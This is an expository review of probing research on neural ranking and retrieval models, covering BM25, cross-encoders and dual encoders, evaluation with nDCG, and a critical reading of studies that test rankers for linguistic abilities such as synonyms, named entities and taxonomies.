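# What probing shows about the linguistic and matching abilities of neural ranking and retrieval models

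## How neural rankers work and where a probe can look

A ranker is a model that estimates how well a text answers a search query, and a neural ranker is one that does this with a neural network. A search system uses the ranker to give each of many texts a relevance score, then returns them in order of score. Neural rankers spread quickly after October 2018, when Google introduced BERT, a language model that turns a text into vectors of numbers. Three months later, Nogueira and Cho reported the first use of BERT for ranking (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2021, *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*). Before the end of 2019, both Google and Microsoft had confirmed that they used models of this type in web search.

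These rankers work better than the formulas that came before them, but nobody can tell from their millions of parameters why one text scores above another. *Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example ranking for the query "can you do yoga from a chair". The top result, with a score of 9.37, is a page of yoga poses to do in a chair. A buying guide to yoga-ball chairs is fourth with 9.31, the same score as a page on seated twists. The buying guide contains the right words but does not answer the question. We cannot tell from the scores alone whether the ranker counted words or related meanings and got this one slightly wrong.

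Probing methods test whether a trained ranker has some well-understood ability, such as recognising names, spotting synonyms or matching the words of the query. A property is encoded if it can be predicted from the ranker's internal vectors, and used if removing or altering it inside the ranker changes the ranking. Much of the dispute over probing is about whether encoded properties are also used.

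### Scoring by words: BM25

The usual point of comparison is BM25, a formula from the 1990s that still supplies the first list of candidates in many search systems. It looks only at words that the query and the text share. In the form that Lin and colleagues give, the score of a text *d* for a query *q* is

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q\cap d}\log\frac{N-\mathrm{df}(t)+0.5}{\mathrm{df}(t)+0.5}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tf}(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{\mathrm{tf}(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{l_d}{L}\right)}$$

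The logarithm is the inverse document frequency (idf) of the term *t*. *N* is the number of texts in the collection and df(*t*) is the number that contain the term, so a rare term weighs more than a common one. The second fraction increases with tf(*t*,*d*), the number of times the term occurs in the text, but each repetition adds less than the one before, and the fraction never exceeds *k*₁ + 1. The ratio of the text's length *l_d* to the average length *L* lowers the scores of long texts, because a term tends to occur more often in a longer text. The engineer chooses the values of *k*₁ and *b*.

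Take an invented collection of a million passages, of which 1,000 contain "yoga" and 10,000 contain "chair". With natural logarithms, the idf of "yoga" is 6.91 and that of "chair" 4.60. (Search systems commonly drop words like "can", "you" and "a" beforehand.) Set *k*₁ to 1.2 and *b* to 0.75. In a passage of average length, a term that occurs once has a second fraction of exactly 1, and a term that occurs twice has 1.375. A passage with "yoga" twice and "chair" once therefore scores 6.91 × 1.375 + 4.60 × 1, or about 14.09. Small changes to the passage move the score like this:

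| "yoga" occurs | "chair" occurs | Passage length | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 time | average | 14.09 |
| 1 time | 2 times | average | 13.22 |
| 2 times | 1 time | twice the average | 10.67 |
| 0 times | 0 times | any | 0 |

The last row shows the formula's main weakness. A passage on "seated stretches for older people" might be just what the searcher needs, but it scores zero. Lin and colleagues give the example of a searcher who types "tragic love story" when Shakespeare wrote of "star-crossed lovers". Neural rankers can in principle match different wordings of the same idea, and much probing research examines how far they do so and how much of BM25 they have relearned.

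### The cross-encoder

A cross-encoder reads the query and the passage together, for example the query about yoga and the passage "10 yoga poses you can do in a chair".

The first step is to join the two texts into one sequence of tokens. A token is a word or, for words outside the model's vocabulary, a piece of a word. The sequence starts with a special marker called CLS (short for "classification"), and a separator marker follows each text. If every word in this example is a single token, the sequence has 19 tokens: seven for the query, nine for the passage and three markers. The model then looks up a vector for each token and adds to it one vector for the token's position and another for its segment (query or passage). In BERT-base, the model size that most early studies examined, each vector has 768 numbers and the input is limited to 512 tokens.

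The vectors then pass through twelve layers. In each layer, attention computes a set of weights for each token over all the tokens in the sequence and uses them to mix the tokens' vectors. A small network then transforms each result separately. The layer outputs 19 new vectors, which are the representation of the text pair at that layer. Because the query and passage share one sequence, the vector for "chair" in the query can take in information from "chair" in the passage from the first layer on. By the end of the twelfth layer, the vector at the CLS marker has gone through twelve rounds of mixing, each of which can add information from any other token.

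The score comes from that one vector. In the design that Wallat, Beringer and colleagues (2023) examine in *Probing BERT for Ranking Abilities*, a single linear layer converts it into a number:

$$s(q,d)=w\cdot h^{(12)}_{\text{CLS}}+c$$

where $h^{(12)}_{\text{CLS}}$ is the twelfth-layer vector at the marker and *w* and *c* are learned. Fan, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A Linguistic Study on Relevance Modeling in Information Retrieval*, put a small multi-layer network in the same place. Either way, the last-layer vectors of the other 18 tokens go nowhere: nothing in the ranker reads them. A property that shows up only there cannot affect the score, however easily a researcher can extract it.

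Google first trained BERT to guess masked words in a large amount of ordinary text, which is called pretraining. To turn BERT into a ranker, engineers fine-tune it by continuing the training on queries paired with relevant and non-relevant passages. The scoring layer, which starts untrained, learns at the same time. Probing studies can then compare the fine-tuned ranker with plain BERT. If the ranker encodes a property better, the ranking task has strengthened it.

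Because a cross-encoder reads the query and passage together, it has to run the whole computation again for every pair. This is infeasible for a collection of millions of passages, so a cross-encoder normally reorders a short list of candidates that BM25 or another fast method has retrieved.

### The dual encoder

A dual encoder avoids the repetition by keeping the two texts apart. The query goes through the layers alone, and so does the passage. Each ends up as a set of token vectors, which the model reduces to one vector, either by taking the one at the CLS marker or by averaging over the tokens (average pooling). Only then do the two texts meet, in a simple operation such as an inner product:

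$$s(q,d)=u_q\cdot v_d$$

Since $v_d$ does not depend on the query, a search system can compute and store all its passage vectors in advance. When a query arrives, the system encodes it once and looks up the nearest passage vectors.

The layers of a cross-encoder can represent the match between query and passage, so a probe can look for it there. In a dual encoder, no layer processes both texts, and the passage vector is computed before the query is entered. To test whether a dual encoder encodes a property of the pair, such as its BM25 score, researchers therefore have to combine the two texts' representations themselves. Wallat, Hinrichs and Anand (2024), in *Causal Probing for Dual Encoders*, average the token vectors of each text and then average the two results. This is a reasonable choice, but the ranker itself never computes the combined vector.

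In 2024, Wallat and colleagues described dual encoders as widely used for the first stage of retrieval in passage and document search, question answering, and systems that fetch texts for a language model to draw on. Cross-encoders handle the second stage, where the list is short enough to make their heavier computation practical. This division of work may have changed by 2026.

### Training data, test sets and nDCG

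Most of the rankers in the probing literature were trained on MS MARCO, a dataset that Microsoft released in 2016. It contains real questions from the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing and about 8.8 million short passages from web pages. Its training set for passage ranking has 502,939 queries, with on average just over one passage each that a human assessor marked as relevant. The organisers drew the negative examples from BM25 results that nobody had marked as relevant, so some of them may well be good answers. Because BM25 retrieves passages that share words with the query, a ranker cannot tell the negatives from the positives by checking for shared words alone.

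One relevant passage per query gives researchers little to test a ranker with, so for evaluation they use the Deep Learning track of TREC, a yearly series of evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST. The 2019 passage test uses the MS MARCO collection but has about 215 judgements per query, on a four-grade scale. MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues (2020), who built part of their test suite *ABNIRML* on these judgements, report that assessors rated 7 per cent of the passages highly relevant, 19 per cent relevant, 17 per cent only on topic and 56 per cent not relevant. The test has few queries, however. Wallat and colleagues (2023) gave the size of the test split as 200, but only 43 of those queries have judgements. A few queries can noticeably shift an average over 43, so when a study reports a small loss in ranking quality, the loss may come from only a few queries.

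The usual measure of that quality is nDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain. It gives credit for relevant texts, more credit for highly relevant ones, and less the further down the list they stand:

$$\text{DCG}=\sum_{i}\frac{2^{\,\mathrm{rel}_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \text{nDCG}=\frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the ideal order}}$$

Here rel*ᵢ* is the grade of the text at rank *i*. Suppose a ranker returns three passages with grades 3, 0 and 1, in that order. The first contributes 7, the second 0 and the third 1/log₂4, or 0.5, for a total of 7.5. The ideal order (3, 1, 0) would give 7.63, so nDCG is 0.98. If the ranker instead returns them in the order 0, 3, 1, nDCG falls to 0.64. Researchers usually compute nDCG over the top ten or twenty results and average it over queries. Texts without a judgement count as not relevant, which can penalise a ranker for finding good passages that the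 assessors never saw.

### Probes and the places to apply them

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train to predict a property from a ranker's representations while the ranker itself stays frozen. They start from a set of inputs *x* with known labels *y*, for instance sentences in which every word carries its part of speech, or query–passage pairs with their BM25 scores. They run each input through the ranker and record the representation $h^{(\ell)}(x)$ at some layer $\ell$. Then they look for the probe *g* whose predictions come closest to the labels:

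$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \text{loss}\left(g_\theta\!\left(h^{(\ell)}(x_i)\right),\,y_i\right)$$

Training changes only θ, the probe's parameters. If the probe then does better than chance on unseen inputs, the vectors must contain information about the property. In the 2023 study, Wallat and colleagues sampled 60,000 query–passage pairs from MS MARCO, trained a two-layer network on 40,000 of them and kept the rest for validation and testing. Chance is a weak baseline, and choosing a fair one is a separate topic.

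What researchers can learn about a ranker depends on where they measure it. The score is the easiest place to measure because it requires no access to the ranker's internals. Researchers give the ranker two passages that differ in one respect and compare their scores. This shows how the ranker behaves, which is what a user of the search engine cares about, but not how it computes the scores. A ranker that scores passages higher when they contain the query's words could be counting those words or using a broader representation of the topic.

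A probe can also look further in, at the final representation, which is the output of the last layer. One reason to study only this layer, an approach called last-layer probing, is that the ranker computes its score from it. How far that reason holds depends on the architecture. In a dual encoder with average pooling, every token's final vector enters the score, but in a cross-encoder only the vector at the CLS marker does. A probe that draws on all the tokens of a cross-encoder, as the one in the 2023 study does, can therefore succeed on information that the scoring layer never receives. A probe's failure is just as hard to interpret. A ranker may identify the names in a passage at layer 5, use them to assess the match at layer 8 and pass only the result to later layers. A last-layer probe for names would then find almost nothing, even though the ranker had used them.

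Layer-wise probing addresses that difficulty by training a separate probe on every layer and comparing the results, which shows where a property emerges, peaks and perhaps fades. The probes still measure only whether a layer contains the information. To get evidence that the model uses it, researchers have to remove the information from a layer, or transplant it from another run, and see how the ranking changes.

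### How far the label "last-layer" fits

Wallat and colleagues in 2024 described three earlier studies, by Fan and colleagues, MacAvaney and colleagues, and Lovón-Melgarejo and colleagues, as limited to the models' last layer. The 2023 paper, which shares two authors with the 2024 one, had already described the first two this way. The description supports a real point about a gap in the literature, but it is accurate for only one of the three studies.

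Fan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for three retrieval tasks and probed the original and each fine-tuned version for 16 linguistic properties. Before testing for these properties, they measured how well each layer worked for retrieval and found that the original BERT did best on MS MARCO at its sixth layer. They concluded that one should probe every layer and pick the best, and did so for the 16 properties. However, their table gives only the best layer's result for each property and model, without identifying the layer. The main text shows layer-by-layer curves only for retrieval.

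The difference affects how to read their numbers. Part-of-speech tagging, for example, scores 95.89 with the original BERT and 95.72 after fine-tuning for document retrieval. These scores show that some layer of the ranker, quite possibly an early one, encodes word classes about as well as the best layer of BERT did. The label "last-layer" would imply that the ranker still encodes them at the point where it computes the relevance score, but fine-tuning could have erased them from the top layers entirely without changing the table.

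The label does not fit the work of MacAvaney and colleagues either, because they did not train a probe. They used pair tests, in which each sample consists of a query and two documents that differ mainly in one characteristic, and the ranker's scores show which document it scores higher, if either. The confusion is understandable, since they use "probing" loosely to mean testing for characteristics. But the models they compared include BM25, which has no layers, and a ranker built on the language model T5, which scores a document by how likely the model is to generate the word "true" when given that document. The method works for all of these models because it uses only their output. The 2023 paper describes the output as derived from the last layer, but it derives from every other layer too.

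The third study, *Probing Pretrained Language Models with Hierarchy Properties* (Lovón-Melgarejo, Moreno and colleagues, 2023), does fit the label. It tests whether language models represent taxonomies, in which, say, a spaniel is a kind of dog and a dog a kind of animal. The researchers gave each model the name and definition of one concept at a time and took the output of the last layer, either at the CLS marker or averaged over the tokens. They then checked six inequalities between distances, such as whether a concept lies closer to its parent than to its grandparent, or closer to its parent than to a sibling. They also tried scoring whole sentences by the probabilities of their words, but dropped this method after it performed close to chance.

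So the layer is right, but this study is unusual in two other ways. First, its main evaluation compares distances instead of training a probe. This is a stricter test in one respect, because a hierarchy could be present along a few directions of the vector space and leave the overall distances almost unchanged. In *H-Probes*, by contrast, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) train linear probes on newer language models to recover depth and distance in a tree. Their ablations indicate that the models depend on the directions the probes find, at least in synthetic tasks. Second, Lovón-Melgarejo and colleagues tested general language models such as BERT and two encoders trained to judge sentence similarity. They call the general models cross-encoders, but each text went in alone, and none of the models had been tuned for search. Their findings therefore apply more to the models that rankers are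 built from than to rankers themselves.

None of the three studies shows where in a model an ability arises or fades. If a ranker recognised synonyms well at layer 5 but no longer encoded them at layer 12, the best-layer procedure of Fan and colleagues would record a success, but the published figure would not show that it occurred at layer 5. Distances between last-layer vectors would probably show little. A pair test could detect the ability or miss it, depending on whether the layers in between had used the synonym information before it disappeared.

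## Probes for lexical, syntactic and semantic tasks

To score texts well, a ranker may have to learn a good deal about language, such as which words are nouns, which are names and which mean the same thing. Probes trained on text that linguists have labelled can test whether it has. Cohen, O'Connor and Croft (2018) trained such probes in *Understanding the Representational Power of Neural Retrieval Models Using NLP Tasks*, a few weeks before BERT appeared.

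### A ranker from before BERT

Cohen and colleagues used an LSTM (long short-term memory network) ranker, which reads a text word by word and updates a running state. Its input was a question, an end marker and a candidate answer, so its vectors for the answer's words could reflect the question, as in a cross-encoder. Each word was represented in the input by a fixed, pretrained vector. The network had two LSTM layers, followed by layers of 300 and 200 units and an output score. Cohen and colleagues trained it on open-ended questions from Yahoo's question-and-answer site, froze it and ran four labelled datasets through it.

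The probes predicted each word's part of speech, the type of each name, whether a film review was positive, and whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The first two columns below give F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of the probe's labels that are right) and recall *R* (the share of the true labels it finds) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The other two columns give accuracy.

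| Layer | Part of speech | Names | Sentiment | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | .022 | .200 | .500 | .333 |
| Word vectors | .917 | .963 | .844 | .590 |
| First LSTM layer | .751 | .927 | .721 | .522 |
| Second LSTM layer | .305 | .810 | .666 | .518 |
| 300-unit layer | – | – | .689 | .527 |
| 200-unit layer | – | – | .668 | .454 |
| Score | – | – | .498 | .366 |

Part-of-speech information fades fastest. A probe on the plain word vectors scores .917, since most words have one usual class, but a probe on the second LSTM layer scores only .305. When Cohen and colleagues trained an identical network directly on part-of-speech tagging, a probe on its second layer reached .954, so the layer can hold this information, but training for ranking did not preserve it.

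They concluded from the table that the ranker discards low-level information (word classes and names) in its upper layers, while more abstract information such as entailment persists. This is convincing for word classes but much less so for the rest. Entailment scores fall little partly because they start low. If we count only the part of each score above random guessing, the second LSTM layer retains 80 per cent of the word vectors' score for names, 72 per cent for entailment, 48 per cent for sentiment and 32 per cent for parts of speech. The figure for names is probably too high, because most words in a news text are not part of a name and a fairer baseline would be above .200. An identical network trained on entailment reached .873 at its second layer, so the ranker's .518 is well below what that layer can hold.

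The design rests on the data processing inequality. If a layer *Z* depends on the input *X* only through an earlier layer *Y*, then

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. A later layer can lose information about the input but never add any. A probe's score can still rise, however, and the score for sentiment does, from .666 at the second LSTM layer to .689 at the next. The information cannot have grown, so it must have become easier to extract. By the same logic, a fall in the score may mean only that the information has become harder to extract. Cohen and colleagues also trained and tested each probe on the same data, because they wanted to measure the ranker and not the probe's ability to generalise. Some of each score may therefore come from labels that the probe memorised.

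They repeated the procedure with a ranker trained on WikiQA, a set of mostly factual questions with single-sentence answers. At the second LSTM layer, this ranker encoded more information than the Yahoo ranker about parts of speech (.386) and names (.845), but less about sentiment (.593) and entailment (.425). Training set size probably doesn't explain the difference, because cutting the Yahoo set to the size of WikiQA did not significantly change the Yahoo ranker's probe results. The information a ranker encodes seems to depend on the kind of question it was trained on.

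Probe scores can also fall with depth in models that were not trained for ranking. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports probes for a word's identity and its inflection (plural or past tense, for example) at increasing depth in general language models. The probes are scored by selectivity, which is their accuracy minus the accuracy on a control task with random labels. In BERT-base, selectivity for word identity falls from .906 at the bottom to .629 at the top, while selectivity for inflection rises from .941 to .960. In DeBERTa-v3-large, selectivity for word identity falls from .920 to .318. To attribute a loss to training for ranking, researchers need to compare the ranker with the same model before that training. No such comparison was available for the LSTM ranker, because it started from random weights above the word vectors.

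### Sixteen tasks and three kinds of retrieval

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT separately for document, answer and response retrieval and compared each resulting model with plain BERT. For documents they used Robust04, a TREC collection of half a million documents with 250 queries that average 2.6 words. For answers they used MS MARCO, and for responses the Ubuntu corpus of technical-support chats, where the ranker has to find the reply to an utterance. Fine-tuning improved ranking quality at the best layer by 23.3 per cent for documents, 45.3 per cent for answers and 51.6 per cent for responses, so all three rankers had learned something that plain BERT lacked.

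They borrowed most of their 16 probing tasks from earlier work on language models and added four that they considered close to matching: synonyms, polysemy, keywords and topics. The examples here are invented.

| Task | What the probe decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | where short phrases begin and end | "the old chair", "broke" |
| Part of speech | each word's class | "chair" is a verb in "chair a meeting" |
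| Named entities | which words are names, and of what | "Leeds" is a place |
| Grammatical errors | which words are wrong | "go" in "she go home" |
| Syntactic link | whether two words depend on each other | "do" and "yoga" in "they do yoga" |
| Syntactic link type | what the dependency is | "yoga" is the object of "do" |
| Word scramble | whether reordered words keep their meaning | "from Leeds to York", "from York to Leeds" |
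| Preposition function | what the preposition itself expresses | "at" in "works at a bank" expresses a place |
| Preposition role | what it marks in this sentence | the same "at" marks an employer |
| Coreference | whether two mentions are the same thing | "Anna" and "her" in "Anna lost her keys" |
| Semantic link | whether two words are linked in meaning | "she" and "leave" in "she wants to leave" |
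| Semantic link type | what that link is | "she" is the one who leaves |
| Polysemy | whether one word has the same sense twice | "bank" of a river, "bank" with a vault |
| Synonyms | whether two words share a meaning | "buy" and "purchase" |
| Keywords | which words best describe a text | "yoga" in a page on yoga poses |
| Topic | the subject category of a text | health or sport |

The first three tasks count as lexical, the next four as syntactic and the other nine as semantic. Here are the scores of plain BERT and the fine-tuned ranker on 11 of the 16 tasks, each from the model's best layer. The scores for names, grammatical errors and keywords are F1, and the rest are accuracy.

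| Task | Documents | Answers | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 95.89 → 95.72 | 95.45 → 95.48 | 95.70 → 95.55 |
| Named entities | 83.51 → 83.16 | 80.10 → 80.95 | 82.16 → 80.72 |
| Grammatical errors | 41.83 → 40.56 | 41.44 → 41.80 | 41.23 → 39.72 |
| Word scramble | 62.04 → 61.87 | 62.17 → 62.87 | 59.91 → 60.19 |
| Preposition role | 78.20 → 79.55 | 77.63 → 79.18 | 79.22 → 80.14 |
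| Coreference | 78.22 → 78.46 | 77.50 → 76.93 | 79.53 → 78.30 |
| Semantic link type | 92.47 → 92.45 | 92.67 → 92.43 | 92.98 → 92.33 |
| Polysemy | 64.10 → 67.10 | 64.10 → 69.10 | 64.10 → 58.90 |
| Synonyms | 66.32 → 78.49 | 66.33 → 75.86 | 66.31 → 80.68 |
| Keywords | 48.66 → 48.98 | 48.84 → 48.72 | 46.66 → 45.95 |
| Topic | 66.93 → 67.82 | 67.70 → 69.16 | 67.34 → 66.11 |

Synonym recognition rises by 10 to 14 points in all three rankers, far more than any other score. The polysemy score rises by 3 points for documents and 5 for answers but falls by 5 for responses. On the other 14 tasks, the score changes by less than 2 per cent of its starting value in 38 of 42 comparisons.

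Fan and colleagues nevertheless found a pattern in the small changes. The document ranker does slightly worse on all seven lexical and syntactic tasks but better on seven of the nine semantic tasks. This fits document search, where queries are a few keywords and relevance depends mostly on topic. The answer ranker does better on 12 of the 16 tasks, including all four syntactic ones, which they took to mean that finding an answer requires more comprehensive language understanding. The response ranker does worse on 12 of the 16, which they saw as a sign that plain BERT already encodes most of what the task needs. Anand and colleagues later summarised the study as showing that rankers lose a little lexical and syntactic ability and gain in semantic matching. That is true of the document ranker but not of the answer ranker, which also improved on syntax.

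It is harder to say whether these differences come from the three kinds of relevance, because each kind has only one dataset and the datasets also differ in size, text length and style. Ubuntu chats, for example, are very different from the edited prose in many of the probing datasets. A model fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of chat messages might get worse at tagging edited prose regardless of what it learned about relevance. A second dataset for each kind of retrieval would have helped to separate the effect of relevance from the effects of these other differences.

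### The query side and the document side

A cross-encoder marks which tokens belong to the query and which to the document, so it could learn to process them differently. To test this, Fan and colleagues put the probing text in one position and masked the tokens in the other, then swapped the positions. They used 12 tasks, leaving out the four that need a pair of inputs, including synonyms and polysemy.

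In the document ranker, keyword extraction improved on the query side and got worse on the document side, while topic classification did the reverse. Fan and colleagues found this reasonable, since queries are short strings of keywords and documents are long articles. In the answer ranker, the question side improved on five tasks and the answer side on seven. The two sides moved in opposite directions on six tasks: part of speech, both syntactic link tasks, both preposition tasks and the semantic link task. This happened on only three tasks in the document ranker and two in the response ranker. Fan and colleagues concluded from these counts that questions and answers differ more linguistically than queries and documents do, although queries and documents differ far more in length.

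The conclusion is interesting, but the evidence for it is thin. A reversal counts equally however small the two changes are, and scores on several of these tasks barely changed in the main comparison, including part of speech (0.03 points) and syntactic link type (0.06). When both changes are close to zero, they will often have opposite signs by chance. The inputs were also unusual for the Robust04 ranker. Its query position normally holds two or three keywords, but the probing experiment put a whole sentence there, next to a masked document. The result shows how the ranker encodes a sentence in that position, which may have little to do with how it encodes a query.

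### What weakens the comparison

Plain BERT scores 83.51, 80.10 and 82.16 for named entities in the three columns, although it is the same model in each. The scores differ because Fan and colleagues removed every probing item that contained a word absent from the column's retrieval dataset, so each column uses a somewhat different test. This filter is sensible because it keeps a ranker from losing points over words absent from its fine-tuning data, and comparisons within a column remain fair. But the baselines differ by up to 3.4 points on this task, while fine-tuning changed the score by at most 1.4. We therefore cannot conclude from scores of 83.16 and 80.95 that the document ranker encodes names better than the answer ranker.

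It is also unclear which kind of probe produced the scores. The main text describes a multi-layer network on top of the frozen layers, but the appendix describes a single linear layer, chosen because linear probes had shown better selectivity. A multi-layer probe can recover information that a linear probe would miss, because a linear probe can only weigh and add the numbers in a vector. If the probe was linear, a higher score after fine-tuning may mean that existing information moved into a simpler form. That explanation is somewhat less likely if the probe had multiple layers.

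The most serious gap affects the main result, which is that the largest changes were on the synonym and polysemy tasks. The appendix lists training, development and test items for 14 other tasks, but only test items for these two. Fan and colleagues collected those items, 10,000 for synonyms and 7,600 for polysemy, from a website. It is unclear how a probe could have learned either task. Fan and colleagues may have trained it on part of the test items, or they may have compared the two words' vectors directly without training a probe.

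How to interpret the rise in synonym scores depends on how synonyms were tested. Suppose the test counted two words as synonyms if their vectors were close enough. Fine-tuning for ranking rewards a model for matching a query to a passage with different wording, so it could well move the vectors of related words closer together. Synonym scores would then rise without the model having learned any new synonyms, and it should also become harder to tell two senses of one word apart. The response ranker fits this pattern, with the largest gain on synonyms and a loss on polysemy. But both scores rose for the document and answer rankers, so this effect cannot fully explain the results. It is still plausible that fine-tuning for ranking strengthens synonym recognition, and the agreement among three very different datasets supports this, though the size of the gain is much less certain.

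### Adding an ability through training

Fan and colleagues then asked whether the probing results could help to build better rankers. They chose named entities, keywords, synonyms and semantic link type, and fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on each so that it could label the three retrieval datasets automatically. They tried three ways of giving a ranker these labels. One was to add a vector for each label to the input. Another was to train the model on the labels first and on ranking afterwards. In the third, the model learned both at once, with a weight λ that it also learned:

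$$\text{Loss}=\lambda\,\text{Loss}_{\text{ranking}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{Loss}_{\text{labels}}$$

Fan and colleagues compared the three methods on keywords. Adding the labels to the input changed little, with nDCG for documents going from .459 to .457. Learning the labels and ranking at the same time hurt all three rankers, and the document score fell to .402. Training on the labels first raised the document score to .468 but lowered the other two rankers' scores. Fan and colleagues used this last method for the remaining comparisons.

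Fan and colleagues' joint training may have failed because they put the added task on top of BERT, where it could interfere with every layer that the ranker needed. Cohen and colleagues had tried joint training in 2018 and found that the best layer to share between ranking and the added task was the one where their probes had recovered the most about that task. For names and parts of speech, this was the lower LSTM layer, and sharing a higher layer gave worse rankings.

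The scores below were measured after training on the labels first. MRR@10 is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct answer, counting only the top ten results. Recall@1 is the percentage of cases where the correct response ranks first.

| First trained on | Documents (nDCG@20) | Answers (MRR@10) | Responses (recall@1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing extra | 45.9 | 36.7 | 81.7 |
| Named entities | 45.3 | 38.5 | 80.9 |
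| Keywords | 46.8 | 35.5 | 72.1 |
| Semantic link type | 39.1 | 26.7 | 63.9 |
| Synonyms | 46.3 | 37.0 | 82.6 |

These raw scores are more reliable than the percentages printed beside them, some of which are in the wrong cells. For example, the paper gives the loss on semantic link type for documents as 21.78 per cent, which is actually the figure for responses. The document score falls from 45.9 to 39.1, a loss of 14.8 per cent.

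Training on an ability mostly helped the rankers in which the probes had shown that ability improving. Performance on named entities had improved only in the answer ranker, and training on them helped only that ranker, by 1.8 points. Performance on keywords had improved only in the document ranker, which was also the only one to benefit from training on them. Training on synonyms helped all three rankers, but by less than a point each, even though synonyms had shown the largest improvement in the probes. Fan and colleagues took the agreement as confirmation that the probes had found what matters for each kind of retrieval.

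This may be sound practical advice, but it does not show that the original rankers used these abilities. The extra training produces a new model. If that model ranks better, the labels contained something useful for ranking, but the original ranker may or may not have been using entities already. A gain might even suggest that the original ranker lacked the ability, because extra training on something it already did well should add little.

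Losses are also ambiguous. Training on semantic link types lowered the response ranker's performance by 17.8 points, and Fan and colleagues inferred that semantic links between words are not very useful for retrieval. But fine-tuning had hardly changed the probe score for this task in any ranker, and in the document ranker the score fell by only 0.02 points. A property that survives fine-tuning almost intact is unlikely to have caused such a large loss. The extra training may have overwritten other things that BERT had learned. Training another copy for just as long on meaningless labels would have shown how much of each loss came from the disruption itself, but the baseline had no extra training.

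### Taxonomies

The synonym task covers only whether two words mean the same thing. A search engine also has to relate words at different levels of generality, for instance when a page about spaniels answers a query about dogs. Lovón-Melgarejo and colleagues took taxonomies from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, and measured how often each model's vectors satisfied six inequalities. A score of 50 is chance. The three columns below are for BERT, FastText (which gives each word one vector regardless of context) and a version of RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT) trained to judge sentence similarity. The examples are invented and all start from "spaniel".

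| What should be closer | Example | BERT | FastText | Similarity-trained RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent than grandparent | dog, not animal | 75.8 | 79.7 | 85.2 |
| Parent than sibling | dog, not terrier | 37.9 | 49.9 | 68.6 |
| Parent than distant relative | dog, not Siamese cat | 71.8 | 81.6 | 90.4 |
| Grandparent than sibling | animal, not terrier | 22.3 | 24.1 | 33.7 |
| Grandparent than distant relative | animal, not Siamese cat | 43.0 | 48.5 | 64.8 |
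| Sibling than distant relative | terrier, not Siamese cat | 74.5 | 78.2 | 78.8 |
| Average | | 54.2 | 60.3 | 70.3 |

BERT's average score is barely above chance and lower than that of the much simpler FastText. Its errors are systematic, though. Where it scores well under 50, its vector for "spaniel" is usually closer to "terrier" than to "dog" or "animal", so its vectors reflect similarity more than position in a hierarchy. This may even be an advantage for some searches.

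One of the inequalities is also questionable, because a grandparent and a sibling are both two steps away in the taxonomy, so the tree doesn't determine which should be closer. Lovón-Melgarejo and colleagues acknowledge that they found no expected behaviour for this case in the literature and had to make a choice. Without this inequality, BERT's average would be 60.6 and the similarity-trained RoBERTa's would be 77.6. The ranking of the models would stay the same, but BERT would no longer look close to guessing.

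CTP is a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained to predict which concept is the parent of which. It averaged 37.7, far below chance and below the 53.3 of the RoBERTa model it started from. The distances between its vectors do not follow the hierarchy despite this training, so a test of distances may miss an ability that a model has.

More recently, Dawes and colleagues found that the hierarchy in newer language models occupies only a few dimensions, so an overall distance can easily miss it. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) compares representing a sentence by the average of its token vectors, the vector of a special token or the vector of a random token. Representations that look almost unrelated by the angle between them still give very similar results on many language tasks. Linguistic features seem to lie in weighted combinations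 of dimensions, which a trained probe can detect but a plain distance cannot. In the taxonomy tests, however, averaging beat the special token for every model. For BERT-large, the score on the first inequality was 78.9 with averaging and 68.2 with the special token.

Lovón-Melgarejo and colleagues also trained the models on the hierarchy, using every inequality except the questionable one. BERT's average rose to 64.0 and BERT-large's rose from 57.8 to 70.3. As with Fan and colleagues' interventions, results on other tasks were mixed. The task closest to search was reranking BM25 candidates to find more general terms for a given word. BERT-large's mean average precision, which measures how high the correct terms rank, rose from 7.0 to 12.4, but the similarity-trained RoBERTa's fell from 11.6 to 10.5. In reading comprehension, the similarity-trained MPNet dropped from 69.7 to 43.4 per cent.

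### Embedding models in 2025 and 2026

The BERT-era studies don't show how far their findings hold for the larger language models that engineers now turn into embedding models. An embedding model converts a text into a single vector, as a dual encoder requires. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same before-and-after design on such models. They followed two versions of Llama, with 1.3 and 7 billion parameters, through the steps of LLM2Vec, a method for converting text generators into embedding models.

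Attention in Llama normally runs in one direction, so a word's vector contains nothing about the words after it. LLM2Vec first lets attention run both ways and trains the model to fill in masked words. It then applies contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes others apart. Feng and colleagues probed the last layer after each step. In one task, they tried to predict from each word's vector whether the subject or object of a five-word sentence was a living thing. They also ran control tasks with random labels.

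The original Llama did badly, as expected, when the probe used a word that came before the one in question. Two-way attention fixed this but weakened what the vectors encoded about earlier words, which contrastive training largely restored. When the probes had to tell from a verb's vector whether the action has an end point or lasts over time, two-way attention alone also lowered accuracy and contrastive training raised it again, so that the 7-billion-parameter model beat both sizes of BERT. For ratings of how concrete a word is, the original Llama already did well and the conversion brought no consistent gain. As in the 2021 study, the effect of the training varied with the property. It also varied with the stage of training, which Fan and colleagues could not see because they compared only the start and the end.

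Other researchers have probed the single vector that represents a whole sentence. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trains linear probes to recover the subject, verb and object of simple sentences from the vectors of three models, ModernBERT, EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. There are 77 possible subjects, 77 possible objects and five possible verbs. Every probe was nearly perfect except the one for objects in ModernBERT, which still performed well. These vectors therefore encode who did what to whom, at least in simple sentences.

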